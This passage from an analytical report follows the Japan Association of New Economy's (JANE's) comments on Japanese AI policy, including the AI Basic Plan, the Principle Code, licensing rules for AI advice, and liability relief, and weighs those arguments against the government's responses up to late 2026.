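The Act left much of its practical content to two later documents, the AI Basic Plan and the Article 13 guideline. The Cabinet Office consulted the public on outlines of both in late November 2025, and JANE replied on 27 November. This was JANE's first known submission on AI policy after the Act passed, and JANE filed four more by June 2026.

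### The basic plan and the Article 13 guideline

JANE supported the government's intention to rely on companies' own efforts and asked it to support them, such as with a campaign to encourage companies to publish transparency reports. The outline of the plan also provided for "necessary measures" after the AI Safety Institute, which evaluates AI models for the government, had assessed the risks. JANE asked officials to consult widely with industry before taking these measures, and to check that the measures would not be excessive or obstruct voluntary work.

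The Cabinet Office then released a full draft of the guideline, and JANE commented on 11 December. It agreed with the central idea of setting no single definition or absolute standard of appropriate AI and letting each company decide what to do based on its system's purpose and its own role in society. JANE argued that this approach depended on cooperation with industry, and that a consultation of about a week was too short to gather companies' views, so it asked for a month. It also complained that officials had not explained how comments on the outline had shaped the draft, and that one footnote contained only a promise to list the relevant rules later.

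JANE wanted lighter expectations for providers, the companies that build services on other companies' models. It assumed that developers were fairly large, while many providers were small firms with limited control over the model. Its point about control is stronger than its point about size, because a bank may be far larger than the startup whose model it uses. The bank also decides what the model is for and whether an employee checks its output, and those decisions would get little scrutiny if the guideline lightened every expectation for providers.

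JANE asked for stricter wording on security and privacy than officials had proposed. In their draft, officials called on companies to secure AI appropriately, and JANE wanted to add "with the latest security technology". It made a similar request for the latest privacy protections. JANE cited Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, on robustness and cybersecurity, and Article 10(5)(b), on safeguards for sensitive personal data. Both are binding in the EU, but only for high-risk AI. JANE wanted their content in an unenforceable guideline for AI in general. The request fits poorly with its concern for small providers, which would also have to keep up with the latest technology.

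JANE was more hesitant about watermarks. It read a new passage as asking companies that offer image generation to use them, and questioned whether officials should add this through such a short consultation. It also asked for "flexibility to tolerate moderate failures" in early research, in the words of its English summary, *Submission of Comments on the Draft Guidelines* (2025).

JANE asked the government to review old statutes as well as clarify them. It wanted to keep outdated laws from blocking innovation. It also wanted the state to prevent AI agents (systems that carry out tasks such as purchases by themselves), especially foreign ones, from operating where no law applies. JANE did not say which rules should apply to these agents.

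The Cabinet adopted the first basic plan on 23 December 2025, according to *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026). The government issued the Article 13 guideline the same month.

### The Principle Code and the pressure to comply

The Cabinet Office's intellectual property secretariat drafted the Principle Code for companies that develop generative AI or provide services based on it. Under the draft, these companies would publish information about their models, training data and intellectual property safeguards. They would also answer questions from rights holders preparing to go to court, and from users who wanted to know whether particular web pages were in the training data. A company could decline if it explained why.

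JANE replied on 26 January 2026 that a code without legal force could still compel companies in practice. Investors had begun to judge companies on how they govern AI, and JANE cited the voting guidelines of Glass Lewis, an American firm that advises shareholders. It argued that people would therefore regard a company that did not comply as insincere, which could severely damage its reputation. JANE asked whether the government would protect companies that had good reasons, such as a duty of confidentiality, for explaining instead of complying. It also warned that official templates might become a minimum standard in practice.

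The argument is plausible for listed companies, but JANE named no company that had suffered in this way. Investors who care about AI governance will not necessarily punish a reasoned refusal. The argument also weakens the general case for soft law. If a voluntary code binds in practice, companies face much of the burden of a statute without protections such as a court that can hear their objections.

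JANE accepted part of this reasoning. It preferred binding law here and wanted rights holders to seek evidence under the Code of Civil Procedure, because the courts protect companies better. A judge can order a party to produce documents and can also impose secrecy to protect a company's know-how. Under the draft code, a company would have only the rights holder's written promise not to misuse the information.

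That arrangement would hurt many creators. JANE wrote that rights holders want to know whether developers trained on their work, and that details of a model's architecture would not tell them. But it also wanted companies to be free to refuse to say whether a particular web address was in their training data, because the answer could reveal how they collect data. An illustrator might then have to begin legal proceedings to find out whether they had grounds to sue.

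JANE had a better case on companies that use other developers' models. These companies cannot disclose training data that the developer keeps secret, and JANE noted that the EU's duties on training data apply mainly to providers of general-purpose models. It proposed that companies using others' models disclose only what they control, such as how they choose models and supervise their use.

JANE also argued that the code contradicted the upper house's non-binding resolution against excessive burdens. JANE thought that if the government wanted companies to comply, it should offer them something in return, such as preference in public procurement or a certification mark.

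The government had still not adopted the code that summer. The Cabinet Office, in its published answers to comments on the revised basic plan, listed the code under its provisional name among the measures it was working to establish.

### Insurance advice and the licensing laws

In February 2026 the government asked companies which rules stood in the way of using AI. JANE answered on 10 March with problems reported by eight unnamed member companies, and attached its earlier comments on the Principle Code.

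One member wanted to offer a chatbot that recommends specific insurance policies and financial products, and an agent that could buy and sell them automatically. The Insurance Business Act and the Financial Instruments and Exchange Act reserve such recommendations for registered or qualified people. JANE understood these laws to prohibit the service even if the company held the necessary licence, presumably because software cannot qualify as a salesperson.

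If a customer asks a general chatbot which medical insurance to buy, it may well name a product, and JANE considers it clear that customers use such a service at their own risk. If the customer asks the member's dedicated service the same question, the company risks breaking the law. The company therefore hesitates to launch, even though it could design its service around accurate and current policy terms. JANE called this unreasonable for both customers and competition.

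JANE wanted the government to declare such a service lawful if the company labels the advice as coming from AI and the customer makes the decision and gives the order. If officials could not reach that result by interpreting the law, it wanted parliament to amend the law.

The imbalance appears to be real. In June, seven members of the Regulatory Reform Council wrote that some services had in effect started through large foreign chatbots with only vague attention to whether they were legal, while other new businesses often waited years for an answer. If so, some of the general services may be breaking the law. The government could reduce the imbalance by enforcing the law against them, as well as by relaxing it for dedicated services.

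Licensing exists partly because a seller may steer customers towards whatever pays the highest commission, and JANE's conditions also do not address this. A label saying that the advice comes from AI does not reveal such steering. Customers would be safer if the company also had to disclose its commissions and were as responsible for the chatbot's advice as for an employee's.

JANE described the same conflict in company registration, tax and social insurance, where some work is reserved for other professions. It wanted guidelines to permit AI services that warn of possible errors and leave the final steps to the user. It also asked the government to seek agreement with the professional bodies, which have an interest in keeping that work for their members.

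### Three stages for the Attorney Act

Article 72 of the Attorney Act bars people who are not lawyers from handling legal matters for pay. In November 2025, JANE objected to a Justice Ministry opinion from that August. According to JANE, the ministry thought a service might violate the article merely by summarising question-and-answer articles on labour issues in response to a user's query.

In its March submission, JANE presented a member that wanted AI to review contracts and give a first response to legal questions. The member estimated that such tools could cut experts' working time by up to 90%, a figure that JANE did not support with any data. JANE traced Article 72 to a law of 1933 aimed at unlicensed people who made disputes worse by intervening in them. Its authors had not considered software, so JANE proposed a remedy in three stages:

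1. In the short term, the Justice Ministry should withdraw or revise its guidelines on AI and Article 72.
2. In the medium term, the government should create a special exemption, for example under the Industrial Competitiveness Enhancement Act.
3. In the long term, parliament should legislate that supplying software is not conduct that Article 72 prohibits.

An exemption would let officials test some services and change course if users were harmed. The permanent rule would be much broader, since it would protect even carelessly made products, and JANE did not attach any duty of quality or redress to it. People who cannot afford a lawyer might gain the most from cheap legal software, but they may also be the least able to notice a wrong answer.

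The government had changed its position little by June 2026. JANE reported that an official guide of April 2026 on civil liability for AI still treated legal AI as an assistant to lawyers. Under the guide, a company that provided AI legal analysis without a lawyer's judgment might be practising law illegally. JANE asked for continuous review of this interpretation and of similar ones for tax accountants, labour consultants and sellers of securities and insurance.

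### A duty to connect in elderly care

In one case JANE wanted new restrictions on companies. One member's AI, which used technology from a state-commissioned research project, predicted the behavioural and psychological symptoms of dementia with about 80% accuracy. But many companies that sell billing and record software to care homes did not let outside programs connect to it and limited the export of data, so staff who used the AI had to enter the same information twice.

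JANE acknowledged that no explicit regulation had caused this. It asked for common data standards and for rules letting care homes and their residents move their data to outside AI services. It also wanted to bar software vendors from refusing, without good reason, to connect to specialised AI tools that the government had judged useful to society.

That would almost certainly require a binding rule, because a vendor that profits from a closed system has little reason to open it voluntarily. Officials would also have to judge which AI tools work, and JANE had distrusted that kind of assessment when it opposed certification in January 2025.

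Care providers had entrusted another care company with data on tens of thousands of people, and the company wanted to train AI on this data without obtaining new consent. JANE supported the request on condition that the company took measures to minimise the risk to privacy.

### Liability relief

The government published a draft of the revised basic plan on 19 June 2026 and closed the consultation on 23 June. JANE replied on the last day with 25 comments, beginning with a complaint about the deadline.

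The draft AI Basic Plan committed the government to reviewing the AI Act and other rules actively and continuously to better address the risks of highly capable AI. JANE accepted that rules should keep up with events, but it worried that the cost of adapting to each change would discourage companies from developing products. In its English summary, *Submitted Comments on the "AI Basic Plan (Draft)"* (2026), JANE called for "guideline-based self-regulation as the primary approach". It wanted the review of the Act to consider whether rules were excessive or obstructed voluntary efforts, but it did not suggest considering whether those efforts were working.

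JANE also proposed reducing or removing a company's liability for damages and official sanctions if it follows official guidelines and its AI still causes harm. It wrote that companies would otherwise have no incentive to follow soft law. Five months earlier, it had argued that pressure from investors and concern for reputation could make a voluntary code almost compulsory. Both claims could be true if these pressures affect listed companies but not startups, though JANE did not make that distinction.

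Liability relief would reward companies for following the guidelines, but someone would still have to bear the loss. Suppose a compliant company's AI agent causes an outsider a loss of 10 million yen, and a court would normally hold the company liable for negligence. The outsider would bear the whole loss under full relief, or 5 million yen if the law halved the company's liability. Insurance or a public fund could cover the outsider's loss, but JANE proposed neither.

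Following a guideline would already help a company prove that it took reasonable care. Relief would therefore matter most where the company followed the guideline but was still negligent, perhaps because the guideline was out of date or the company ignored an obvious danger. Leaving victims without compensation in these cases is hard to justify. Requiring companies by law to carry insurance in return for relief would keep the incentive and protect victims better.

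Courts would also need a way to decide which companies had complied. The Article 13 guideline sets no absolute standard and lets each company choose its own measures, which is why JANE welcomed it. For relief to work, the government would have to write more precise guidelines or have someone certify compliance. Either step would reduce the flexibility that JANE values in soft law.

The seven Regulatory Reform Council members took up a milder version six days later. They suggested the government consider giving some legal predictability to companies that follow its AI guidelines, but they did not propose reducing damages. They also noted that Japan had yet to design liability and victim-relief rules that reflect how autonomous an AI system is.

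JANE now wanted more on confidential computing than it had in January 2025, when it asked only for information. The government planned to use advanced AI to search its important systems for vulnerabilities, and JANE wanted the government to work towards making confidential computing a procurement requirement for these searches.

### The final plan and the review of the Act

The Cabinet Office received 8,774 comments on the draft plan, 153 of them from organisations. Its published selection of comments is anonymous, but several passages match JANE's wording. Officials answered the complaint about the deadline by blaming the schedule and promising more ways for industry to give its views, including individual meetings. They also agreed to study civil liability using a wider range of cases, because JANE had found the April guide too limited to help companies plan their services. The selection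 does not include JANE's proposal for liability relief.

The government kept the review of the Act. On 10 July, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said the state would revise the Act and related rules so that it could evaluate high-performance AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The Cabinet approved the plan four days later, MLex reported in *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026). In the final text, the Cabinet Office calls the government's approach "responsible agile governance" and says ministries will work together to review their systems, including those under the Act.

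In June, Takaichi had also announced an AI and digital reform council to lead an overhaul of rules across ministries. At its first meeting on 22 October, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara asked for progress on revising the Act and related laws, and for a stronger AI Safety Institute. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he wanted an interim summary of three other priorities by the end of the year, and more detailed work on AI governance soon after New Year.

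Two of JANE's concerns also came before the council. Outside experts asked it to settle who is bound by a contract that an AI agent makes, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明* (2026). The same news site reported that the council's draft list of issues also included the work reserved for licensed professions, and that a specialist panel began discussing both questions on 24 November and planned to agree on a basic approach by the end of the year.

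The review of the Act moved further from JANE's position. 日本時事新聞 reported in *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026) that a separate government panel met on 26 October and turned to working groups, including one on amending the Act. On 11 November the working group discussed a draft that would require companies with AI above a certain capability level to take safety measures. 日本時事新聞 reported that the law would also provide for reports to the state, official recommendations, and orders backed by penalties.

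Such a law would resemble the bill that LDP lawmakers proposed in February 2024. It would conflict with JANE's call for duties without penalties, though perhaps not with its acceptance of duties in principle. Many JANE members build services on other companies' models, so the main duties might not fall on them. But they could still pay more if a developer passed on the cost of complying, or lose access to its model if it left Japan.

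In January 2025, JANE accepted that more rules might become necessary but did not say when. Its latest known submission on AI policy dates from June 2026, so it is unclear whether JANE would make an exception to self-regulation for the most capable models.
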